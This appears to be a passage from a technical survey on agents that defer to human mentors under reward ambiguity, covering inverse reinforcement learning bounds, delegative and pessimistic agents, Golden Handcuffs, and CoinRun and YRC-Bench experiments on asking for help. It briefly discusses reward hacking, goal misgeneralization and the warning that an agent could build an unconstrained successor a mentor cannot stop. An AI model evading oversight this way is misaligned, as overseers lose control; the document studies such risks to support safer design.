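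The 2017 experiment used small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. When the robot could recognise each terrain directly, the cautious version reliably avoided the lava. It also did well in a test where lava resembled the target on one sensor and grass on another. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 numbers per square and had no separate signal for lava. It still did well when the designer fitted the reward to those numbers. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

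The robot avoided unfamiliar terrain but never asked about it, so it would also have avoided an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to solving this. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does something similar with demonstrations. Its robot estimates which features a person was probably not paying attention to, then asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. People who received the robot's explanations gave more informative demonstrations than people who got no guidance or only watched the robot.

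### Why an average is not agreement

A simpler way to handle several reward functions is to maximize their average. This discards the disagreement, since maximizing expected reward gives the same plan as maximizing the single mean reward function. The agent therefore always has a best plan and no reason to ask.

An average also depends on the scale of each function, which has no effect on the ranking of plans under that function. Return to the three plans and take the weights from the earlier example: 0.90 for the wall, 0.06 for the coin, 0.03 for coin OR wall, and 0.01 for coin AND wall (at any time in the episode). The average scores are:

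| Coin function multiplied by | Coin and stop | Wall only | Coin, then wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 | **5.3** | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.1 | **7.7** |
| 100 | **39.5** | −18.5 | 34.7 |

Each multiplication leaves the coin function's ranking of the plans unchanged, but the plan with the highest average is different each time. In the first row, the agent skips the coin to save 1 point, although a plan acceptable under every hypothesis was available. Multiplying a function by a positive number or adding a constant to it can't affect whether the hypotheses agree on a ranking.

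Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prefer averaging to worst-case planning, which they argue can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. They derive a formula for the average over a bounded set of rewards consistent with an expert's behaviour. For an expert who always acts optimally, the average is 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 for any other action there. In their simulations, the controls were reversed in the new environment, and the agent mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions. If the expert had been heading for a particular place, this would lead the agent away from it.

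Other recent methods fall between the average and the worst case. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three ways of combining reward models that Coste and colleagues tested are limits or approximations of one formula:

−β ln(average of e^(−*r*/β)),

where *r* is each model's score and β is now a measure of tolerance for risk. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 10 and two score it at 0. A very large β gives the mean, 8, and a β close to zero gives the minimum, 0. At β = 5 the result is about 5.9. The penalty for disagreement approximates this well when β is large, but at β = 0.5 it gives −8, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Every version of the formula turns the disagreement into a single score, so a builder who wants the system to ask must measure the disagreement separately.

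Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst case over an infinite set. They assume that the written reward has a correlation of *r* with the true one in the situations that a trusted reference policy visits, and allow every reward function that satisfies this. If rewards are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the true improvement over that policy is at least

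*r* × *g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *g*²).

Here *g* is the gain in written reward and χ² measures how far the new policy moves from the situations the reference policy visits. With *r* = 0.8 and *g* = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2 if χ² = 2, but if χ² = 10 the policy could be worse than the reference by as much as 1. The guarantee doesn't cover policies that enter situations the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. In five test environments, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier method that planned with the written reward and penalized departures from the reference policy.

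### Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning

A learner can also act on its best guess and rely on a person to correct it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that works for the same person on a series of tasks. Each task has a known reward, such as points for parking a car, and the person also has an unknown reward θ that applies to every task, such as one for not boxing in the neighbours. The best behaviour maximizes the sum of the two. Doubling θ would not change the best behaviour if θ were the only reward, but here it makes courtesy count for more relative to parking. If θ assigns a number to each state, two versions of θ give the same optimal behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by a constant.

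The protocol allows an adversary to choose the tasks. In each round:

1. The agent proposes the policy that is best for the θ at the centre of its set of remaining candidates.
2. If the policy falls short of the best possible one by less than ε, the person accepts it.
3. Otherwise the person is surprised and demonstrates the best behaviour, and the agent discards the candidates that this contradicts.

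The agent keeps its candidates inside an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in *d* dimensions, where *d* is the number of unknown weights. A surprise means that the true θ favours the person's behaviour over the agent's, while the central θ did not. The demonstration therefore cuts the ellipsoid through its centre, and the agent encloses the remaining half in a new, smaller ellipsoid. Each cut reduces the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(*d* + 1))), and no cut removes the candidates very close to the true θ. The number of surprises is therefore at most

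2*d*(*d* + 1) ln(4√*d* / ε).

For ten weights between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065, however many tasks there are. An adversary can force a number of surprises proportional to *d* ln(1/ε). If the agent can design the tasks, it needs far fewer demonstrations, because it can test every state's weight at once and halve all the remaining ranges with each demonstration. Seven demonstrations are then enough to find every weight to within 0.01.

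The bound assumes that the true θ is among the initial candidates and stays the same across tasks. It also assumes that the agent knows how each environment works, and that the person notices every serious shortfall and then demonstrates optimal behaviour. If the person can show only single runs instead of a complete policy, the bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

Later work has tightened the limits on the learner's total loss in a closely related problem, where the learner sees the person's own choice after every round. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) notes that an earlier limit was finite but grew exponentially with *d*. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) proves that the best achievable expected total loss is on the order of √*d*, although the computation its method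 needs grows exponentially with *d*.

These bounds limit mistakes or losses, whereas a KWIK bound limits questions. Suppose one weight θ, between −1 and 1, is unknown. In each task the agent chooses between an action worth θ + *R*, where *R* is known, and an action worth 0. With ε = 0.01, an agent that acts on the middle of the remaining range surprises the person at most seven times. An agent that asks whenever neither choice is sure to be within ε of the better one avoids these surprises but may need almost 200 questions, because an adversary can order the tasks unfavourably, as it can with thresholds.

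When a person can check the policy before the agent uses it, the only loss from a surprise is the time taken by a demonstration. In the single-run version, the agent has already taken the bad action before the person demonstrates the best behaviour from the state where the agent erred.

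## Deferring when mistakes cannot be undone

A demonstration that comes after an error helps only if the agent can still recover. If a CoinRun agent drops off a one-way ledge and leaves the coin behind, the mentor can explain that the coin was the goal, but the agent can't go back for it. Unlike a wrong label in the earlier problems, which didn't change which outcomes were still possible, a wrong action can change every state the agent reaches afterwards.

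Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example of such a trap. An agent earns a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves permanently to a state where every reward is 0. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent cannot tell the environments apart before its first move, and without help it can find out which one it is in only by risking the trap, so no algorithm can do well in both.

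Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes several ways it does so. Some researchers assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that somebody resets it to the start at regular intervals. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from the state it has already reached. By that measure, an agent in Kosoy's trap performs perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

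### Delegating unless every hypothesis allows the action

Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to a mentor, who must meet two conditions in every state. The mentor never takes an action that lowers the best long-run reward still available, and takes an optimal long-run action with a probability above ε. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the mentor's behaviour. The agent works as follows:

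1. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, and find its best policy.
2. At each step, take the action this policy recommends if every remaining hypothesis says that the mentor might take it. Otherwise, delegate.
3. Update the weights, and discard any hypothesis whose weight falls below a limit η.

This is the unanimity rule applied to safety, so the agent's own actions never lead into a trap as long as the true hypothesis is on the list. In the example, the agent delegates once, sees the mentor take *a*, and drops the hypothesis under which *a* is fatal. The hypotheses have to agree that an action is safe, but not that it is best, so the agent can try several safe actions and do much better than a mentor who seldom picks the best one.

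Delegations are limited because each one is informative. When the agent delegates a recommended action, the probability that the mentor takes it is zero under hypotheses with a weight of at least η, but above ε under the hypothesis used to recommend it. The mentor's choice therefore provides information at least proportional to ηε. With *N* equally likely hypotheses at the start, the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of ln *N*/(ηε).

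The theorem assumes a discount factor γ, so the agent's planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. As the horizon grows, the average loss per step falls in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). But the other factors in the bound are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and non-fatal errors that cause little loss, the loss bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 55 million steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1.

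### When the risks multiply

A finite list of hypotheses suits only small problems. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, rely instead on similarities between situations. At each of *T* steps, their agent sees an input and either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(*x*, *y*) is the probability that action *y* on input *x* avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. The agent never observes payoffs, because in practice people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

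Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Ordinary online learning only requires the average loss per step to approach zero, but here the total must approach zero as *T* grows. An agent that makes a thousand mistakes in a million steps has an error rate of 0.1%, but if each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 23,000.

The paper's main assumption, *local generalization*, is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

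|μ(*x*, mentor's action at *x*) − μ(*x*, mentor's action at *x*′)| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′).

A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably call for similar treatment. If every departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the agent would have to avoid all mistakes. Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible even for some policy classes with finite VC dimension.

Local generalization alone is not enough. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and an adversary divides this interval into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and the adversary picks which one independently of the other sections. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and riskiest in the middle, where the risk is 1 in 20,000 if *L* = 1. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections.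 If it guesses there, it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly avoid it.

The paper proves that if the share of steps on which an algorithm asks a question approaches zero as *T* grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1, because the adversary can always use more sections than the agent has questions. To rule this out, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited capacity. Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are "smooth", meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as probable as it would be under a uniform distribution.

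### Few mistakes near familiar inputs

Under these assumptions, the following algorithm works for two possible actions, and a standard extension covers more:

1. Replace the policy class with a finite set of policies that approximates it, and give them equal weights.
2. At each step, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability, and lower the weight of every policy that predicted the wrong action.
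3. If no question came up, draw a policy according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Look for a recorded input within a distance *r* on which the mentor took that action. If there is one, take the action. If not, ask the mentor and record the answer.

Steps 2 and 3 are a version of Hedge, a standard method for learning which of several advisers to follow, and they limit the number of mistakes. Step 4 limits the harm from each mistake, since a mistake within distance *r* of a recorded answer adds at most *Lr* to the chance of catastrophe. The agent can follow a policy that the others contradict, because the mentor has already taken the same action in a similar situation.

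Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret is on the order of T^(−1/(2*n*+1)) and the number of questions is on the order of T^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of input dimensions. For a million steps and one dimension, regret is 0.01 and the agent asks 100,000 questions. With ten dimensions, regret is about 0.5 and the number of questions is 720,000, so the agent would ask most of the time.

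The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, the agent may too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it.

### Earning reward as well as staying safe

An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything useful. The 2025 paper therefore adds rewards and considers Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. It compares separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so an agent that enters a trap loses reward at every later step. Plaut and colleagues prove their result through three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

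1. Start with an algorithm that learns by seeing the correct action at every step. Show it the correct action on a random sample averaging *k* of the *T* steps. Its regret is then at most *T*/*k* times the bound for *k* fully observed steps.
2. Follow the resulting algorithm in familiar states and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones. This keeps the total harm small as well as the number of mistakes.
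3. Run the same algorithm in a Markov decision process, where "harm" now includes the effect of a wrong action on the next state. If the expected total harm is at most *R* for every way of measuring it that satisfies local generalization, the agent loses at most (*T* + 1) × *R* in reward.

The third reduction works because, when total harm is small, the probability of being in any given set of states at any given step differs only slightly between the agent's run and the mentor's. Since *R* shrinks as *T* grows, the average loss per step approaches zero.

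The total loss and the number of questions are both on the order of T^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). For a million steps, this is about 32,000 with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say an initial set of recorded data could improve these figures considerably. Unlike Kosoy's result, their theorem allows infinitely many states, and they know of no earlier guarantee of this kind that does.

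The agent learns only from the mentor's actions, so its behaviour doesn't depend on the reward function, and the bound holds for every reward function at once. In a CoinRun level that met the assumptions, the agent would do nearly as well as the mentor whether the goal was the coin or the wall, without finding out which.

However, the ambiguity can return through the way the agent measures distance. If its representation treats a level with a moved coin as almost identical to a training level, the agent will reuse the mentor's old actions without asking, and local generalization will fail for any moderate *L*. The algorithm has to compute distances perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They call building such a detector a major open problem.

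### Pessimism about anything new

A Bayesian agent does not need a distance measure if its hypotheses include enough ways for new events to be disastrous. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that collects the most probable world-models until their combined weight exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. The agent also samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's expected reward in the sampled world exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case reward is 0, the lowest possible.

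Suppose some event has never happened. One world-model matches the true environment until the event occurs, and then predicts zero reward forever. No past observation can rule out this model. As long as the agent considers the model, causing the event has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either does something else or defers.

Odd hypotheses like these make a learner that requires unanimity ask too often, but here they protect against dangerous events without anyone having to list those events in advance. The probability that the agent ever causes a given event before it has happened under the mentor's control is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the prior weight of the world-model in which the event is disastrous. If *w* is 0.00001, β must be at least 0.9999995 for this bound to be at most 5%.

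Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that its probability of deferring approaches zero, but they give no rate for either. The agent can outperform its mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to choose the higher reward more than half the time.

### Golden Handcuffs

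Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect with a simpler design. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −*L*. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent expects similar rewards in familiar situations, but hypotheses that predict −*L* still have some weight in new ones.

If the agent assigns probability *p* to receiving −*L* forever under its best plan, that plan's predicted value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*. A mentor takes over whenever this value is −1 or less. With *L* = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough for the mentor to take over.

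The agent also leaves deliberate exploration to mentors. At step *t*, with probability *t*^(−1/3), it hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for ln *t*/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, mentors would control about 70% of steps around the millionth and about 4% around the trillionth.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that regret grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε) for any ε above zero, where regret is the number of steps at which some mentor with a non-negligible chance of selection would outperform the agent by more than a fixed amount. The constants depend heavily on *L*. With *L* = 999, one term in the underlying bound exceeds the largest possible total until *T* passes about 2 × 10²⁰.

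This regret compares the agent with what a mentor could achieve from the agent's current situation, so an agent already in a trap could satisfy it. The safety theorem has to exclude that case. It states that the agent's own planning will never be the first to cause any event that a short enough program can recognise. A mentor has to cause it first. The theorem requires

*L* ≥ 2^(*K* + *C*),

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and *C* is a fixed constant. Each extra bit doubles the required *L*, so an event that takes 100 more bits to describe needs an *L* about 10³⁰ times as large. A larger *L* also makes the agent defer more readily. In return, a single slip by a mentor doesn't remove the protection. If *L* is 1,000 times the minimum, the agent's own planning can't cause any of the event's first 36 occurrences, provided *C* is large enough to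 cover the theorem's hidden constants.

Ebtekar and Cohen present the design as an improvement on the 2020 agent. It allows several mentors and has both a rate of learning and a safety bound that doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment. But it treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may also block beneficial outcomes that no mentor can achieve. They also warn that the agent could build a successor without the safety constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

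### Identical deferrals, different outcomes

No computer can run the exact Golden Handcuffs agent, so a working version would need an approximate model of the world. Suwandi (2026) shows in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that such a version can defer at exactly the right times and still fail.

The counterexample has two equally likely environments. In the first, action 0 earns 1 and action 1 earns 0, and in the second the rewards are reversed. Both actions therefore have an average value of 0.5, and the exact planner breaks the tie by choosing action 0. The approximate planner's model differs only in predicting slightly more than 0.5 for action 1, so it chooses action 1. Each planner defers only if its best predicted value is 0 or less, so neither defers. If the first environment is the real one, the exact planner succeeds and the approximate planner fails, however small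 the error in its model.

Suwandi notes that the example doesn't refute the Golden Handcuffs theorems under their own assumptions. The exact planner was also lucky, since it would have failed in the second environment. But the example means engineers can't show that an approximate agent is safe just by checking that it defers when the ideal agent would. A learner that required the two hypotheses to agree on the best action would have deferred here.

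Even matching the ideal agent's deferrals requires a very accurate model. Suppose the approximate model's probabilities for whole sequences of events are off by at most *b*. Its predicted values can then be off by (*L* + 1)*b*, and a cautious builder would raise the threshold for deferring by that amount. With *L* = 999 and a threshold of −1, an error of 0.2% raises the threshold to 1, the highest possible value, and the agent always defers. The guarantee is weakest in rare situations. After a history that had a one-in-a-million probability in training, the bound on the error in predicting what follows is a million times the bound for a whole training episode.

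### What each method requires

The methods that assume least about the environment are the hardest to compute:

| Method | Mentor | Prior or hypothesis class | Environment | Can a computer run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | finite list that includes the truth | finitely many states and actions | yes, for short lists |
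| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | fixed policy, safe enough to serve as the standard | known policy class of limited capacity, no prior over environments | similar inputs allow similar actions | yes, but very slowly |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | the same | the same | the same for state changes, with fully observed states | yes, but very slowly |
| Pessimistic agent | never causes the event in question | countable class that includes the truth and a "disaster" version of it | almost any, with rewards above a positive minimum | only approximately, and only for very simple classes |
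| Golden Handcuffs | the same, for one or more mentors | universal prior over computable environments | any in that prior, with rewards from 0 to 1 | no |

The 2024 algorithm runs very slowly. With one input dimension, a policy class of VC dimension 3 and a million steps, the bound on the number of policies it has to track is about 7 × 10¹⁶.

None of these methods requires a mentor who can recognise every danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to notice that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry out that sequence. Having the mentor choose the action is therefore safer than having them approve the agent's choice. This depends on the mentor acting safely in whatever situation the agent hands over, including ones the mentor would never have entered alone.

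## Reinforcement learning agents that ask for help when the goal is ambiguous

The theorems about deferral assume that the agent has a list of hypotheses or a reliable measure of how familiar a situation is. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has neither. Training produces a single network that outputs actions without keeping track of other goals that would have earned the same rewards. The easiest way to make the agent defer is to have it ask for help whenever the network seems uncertain. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used CoinRun to test whether that is enough.

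### Asking when the agent is unsure

They trained the agent with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on levels where the coin is always at the far right. They used an expert agent in place of a human mentor, having trained it on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose the action for that step only.

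Five of the triggers relied on the probabilities the agent's network assigned to its possible actions. Two made the agent ask when the probability of the most probable action, or of the action it had sampled, fell below a threshold. Two more did the same with the logits, the raw scores from which the network calculates the probabilities. The fifth used the entropy of the whole distribution. Trinh and colleagues did not penalise the agent for asking, and instead compared the triggers at equal rates of asking.

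With each of the five triggers, the agent collected the coin more often than it did alone, even when it asked for help very rarely. The triggers did not differ significantly from one another. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, where the coin was during training. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of a level, so help usually came after it had run past the coin.

The rates of help requests also suggest that, overall, the agent was about as confident on the levels with moved coins as it was in training. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds for asking at percentiles of the values they had recorded in training, so a threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence makes the agent ask on 20% of training steps. On the levels with moved coins, the agent asked at almost exactly the same rate as in training for each threshold.

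The researchers next tried to detect unusual observations directly with Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. They applied it both to the raw image and to the agent's features, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network. Using features worked clearly better than the five confidence triggers, but using raw images was only slightly better than the triggers, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

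An agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did about as well as the anomaly detectors and significantly better than the confidence triggers. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests are spread over the whole level. If an agent asks on 10% of steps, it has an 88% chance of asking at least once in any stretch of 20 steps, including the stretch where it passes the coin. That works in a game where the expert can repair a few bad moves. If a single wrong step were fatal, asking at that rate would prevent only about one such step in ten.

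### Two helpers trained on the test levels

Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the levels with moved coins to find out how much better an agent could do. At each step, a helper chose whether the agent or the expert should act. One helper received the image of the level, and the other received only the agent's features. Developers normally couldn't train such a helper before deployment, but these two gave examples of a good trigger for asking for help. Both did far better than every other method, and also better than the expert playing alone.

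| What the helper saw | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper given the image consistently called the expert when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The helper given the features tended to call the expert near ledges, whether or not a coin was there. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so letting the expert handle those jumps was a good way to collect coins without knowing what a coin is. A deferring agent's high score therefore doesn't prove that it asks for help because the goal is ambiguous.

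Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. During training, the agent could get no useful information from the coin that it couldn't get from the wall, so PPO didn't train it to track the coin. The evidence is indirect, since the features might contain the coin in a form that the helper failed to detect. But the conclusion fits Shah and colleagues' finding that an agent of this kind scores almost the same when the coin is invisible.

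If the diagnosis is right, extra output layers on an already trained agent would all rely on the same fixed features, like reward heads on one frozen language model. They couldn't distinguish two situations that differ only in the coin. A builder who wants the coin among the hypotheses would have to work from the image instead of those features.

### Confidence in one goal and doubt between goals

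Even an agent that represented the coin might not ask for help at the right time, because its confidence in an action doesn't measure whether it has the right goal. Suppose it has just jumped over the coin. A policy that seeks the wall keeps going right with probability 0.98, and a policy that seeks the coin turns back with probability 0.98. Each policy has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, so an agent that follows either one and asks when entropy is high probably wouldn't ask. A learner that held both policies with equal weights would have 1 bit of total uncertainty about the next action, of which 0.86 bits comes from disagreement between the two goals.

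In training, by contrast, the level always ended at the wall, so a policy that seeks the wall has no experience of what comes next, and its action probabilities spread out there. The agent then asks for help because it doesn't know how to continue with its goal, although the question of whether that goal was right arose earlier, at the coin.

While the coin is still ahead, both policies move right, so a learner that compared them would not need to ask for help. It would ask where their routes diverge, which is roughly where the helper with the image called the expert.

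The agent in this experiment also learned nothing from the answers. It took the expert's action and then returned to its own policy, so it had to ask the same question on the thousandth level as on the first. In the example with four reward functions, two answers are enough to settle the goal permanently. The future work that Trinh and colleagues list includes learning from the expert's actions and handing over control for more than one step.

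### ACE: two reward functions and one human choice

An earlier CoinRun experiment had put the question in terms of goals. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used a method called ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Like DivDis, it uses unlabelled data to find different rules that fit the same labels, but here the rules are reward functions for an agent:

1. Train the agent on levels with the coin at the right, and record which situations earned a reward.
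2. Let it explore 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and save the images from the first 50 steps of each. The agent gets no reward information here.
3. Use ACE to compare the new images with the old ones and produce two reward functions that both fit the training rewards. In this case, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. Show a person one picture for each function, of a situation that it scores highly, and ask which is correct.
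5. Train the agent for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, with the chosen function as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues compared four agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of the two rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after the human choice | 71.70% |

More than half the coins lie in the path of an agent that moves right. The standard agent's extra 3.63 percentage points probably come from avoiding monsters and holes. After the human choice, the ACE agent beat the simple rule by 16.20 points, and it turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind.

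Averaging the rewards gave the agent some incentive to collect the coin without any human input, but it also still rewarded the wrong goal. In the original game, touching the coin ends the level, so to get both rewards the agent would have to visit the wall first and then come back for the coin. This may partly explain why it collected fewer coins than the agent with the correct reward.

The final figure still leaves more than a quarter of the coins uncollected. Armstrong and colleagues report no score for an agent trained on the true reward in these levels, so it's hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the learned reward rather than the difficulty of the levels. The comparison with the standard agent is also slightly uneven, because only the ACE agents trained on levels with moved coins. This extra training was only 0.05% as long as the standard agent's 200 million steps, but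 a control trained on the same levels with the wall as its reward would have shown whether it helped.

A more serious difficulty is that outsiders can't examine the most important step, which is how ACE gets from the unlabelled images to the two reward functions. ACE is a proprietary algorithm of Aligned AI, where two of the paper's five authors worked, and the paper doesn't explain this step.

The single question also worked because one of the two answers offered was right. As with DivDis, choosing the coin would not have ruled out "touch the coin or reach the wall". And the agent had to explore the new levels before anyone told it the goal, which is harmless in CoinRun but not in an environment with traps.

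Someone who already has levels with moved coins could label the rewards and train on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this is possible but note that a written reward function may be wrong in those unusual cases. They suggest that future methods could treat the goal as undetermined in such cases. Asking a person to choose between two pictures is one way to get the missing information when they would find it hard to write the reward down.

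### YRC-Bench: the same problem in 19 environments

Both experiments used a single game. To test requests for help more widely, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"). A trained agent, the *novice*, faces tasks that differ from its training tasks, and a rule decides at every step whether the novice or an expert acts. Unlike in most earlier work, the rule also decides when the novice takes control back.

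The builder has to choose this rule without access to the expert or the test tasks. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, calls this variant YRC-0. It resembles deployment, where the novice has mastered its training tasks and has never needed help.

For each step the expert controls, the novice loses a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If α is 1, a novice that always hands over control ends up with about zero reward. The benchmark scores each rule over a range of α values because users will differ in how much they mind being asked.

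The preprint compares 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. The methods include the confidence triggers and anomaly detectors from the CoinRun study, random requests for help, and "oracle" rules, which are trained on the test tasks themselves and serve as an upper limit.

No method was consistently the best, and even the most successful ones came first in only three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random again did surprisingly well and beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In the video games and the robot tasks, the best practical method often fell far short of the oracle.

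Danesh and colleagues looked for the cause of this gap by replacing one part of the procedure at a time. A method first proposes candidate rules, such as ten possible thresholds, and then selects the one predicted to do best. Selecting with perfect knowledge of how each candidate would perform on the test tasks made little difference in most environments. Replacing the candidates with the oracle's, which were neural networks trained on the test tasks, improved the results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. The main weakness is therefore that a single threshold on a single score can't capture when a novice needs help, however well it is tuned.

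The oracles' results also support the diagnosis from CoinRun. In 15 environments, the oracles did better with raw observations than with only the novice's features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone acquires little useful information about its own uncertainty.

### Rehearsing with a weakened agent

A builder still needs a way to set a threshold before deployment. Danesh and colleagues propose simulating deployment on the training tasks, with the trained novice standing in for the expert and a deliberately weakened version standing in for the novice. For the mazes and video games, they halved the weakened version's training. For the robot arm, they trained it on 10 demonstrations instead of 100. The builder tries each candidate rule on this pair and keeps the one with the best score.

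Methods tuned in this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. This somewhat overstates how well the rehearsal works, because the researchers left out environments where they couldn't make the weakened copy bad enough, or close enough to the novice's real performance on the test tasks. They had seen the rehearsal do poorly in many of those environments. The rehearsal also requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do after deployment.

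The rehearsal has a deeper flaw when the goal is ambiguous. A half-trained CoinRun agent runs into monsters and falls into holes, so a rule that does well in rehearsal detects clumsiness, but an agent with the wrong goal isn't clumsy. The stand-in expert may also have the same wrong goal, which a rehearsal on the training levels can't reveal.

CoinRun was one of only two environments where perfect knowledge of the candidates' test performance helped noticeably, so the rule chosen in rehearsal was poor there. This is at most indirect evidence about goals, because the paper's sample tasks differ from training in maze size, CoinRun level difficulty or the colour of some blocks. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether agents ask for help when a task gets harder, and provides less evidence about what happens when the task stays easy but its purpose becomes unclear.

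### Disagreement between policies as the trigger

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 seem to test an agent that asks for help when the goals or policies that fit its training disagree. Recent work has mostly improved predictions of when help will be useful. For example, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a policy that alerts a human supervisor during exploration, based on how well the robot is likely to manage alone and how much a person could help. In simulation, the policy beat alerts at a fixed threshold, and in a study with a physical robot it improved exploration and reduced the supervisors' workload. Such a policy could misclassify an agent that runs confidently towards the wrong end of a level as managing well.

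The closest match is theoretical. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend Rejectron, the method that rejects inputs on which two consistent classifiers disagree, to sequences of actions. Their learner has complete demonstrations by an expert in the training environment. From the new environment it has only recordings of the situations the same expert went through, without the expert's actions, much as dashcam videos show the road but not the steering. The algorithm, SeqRejectron, then works as follows:

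1. Keep every policy in the class that matches all the demonstrated actions, and pick any one of them to act.
2. Use the recordings to select a small group of the other consistent policies as *validators*.
3. Follow the chosen policy as long as all the validators recommend the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

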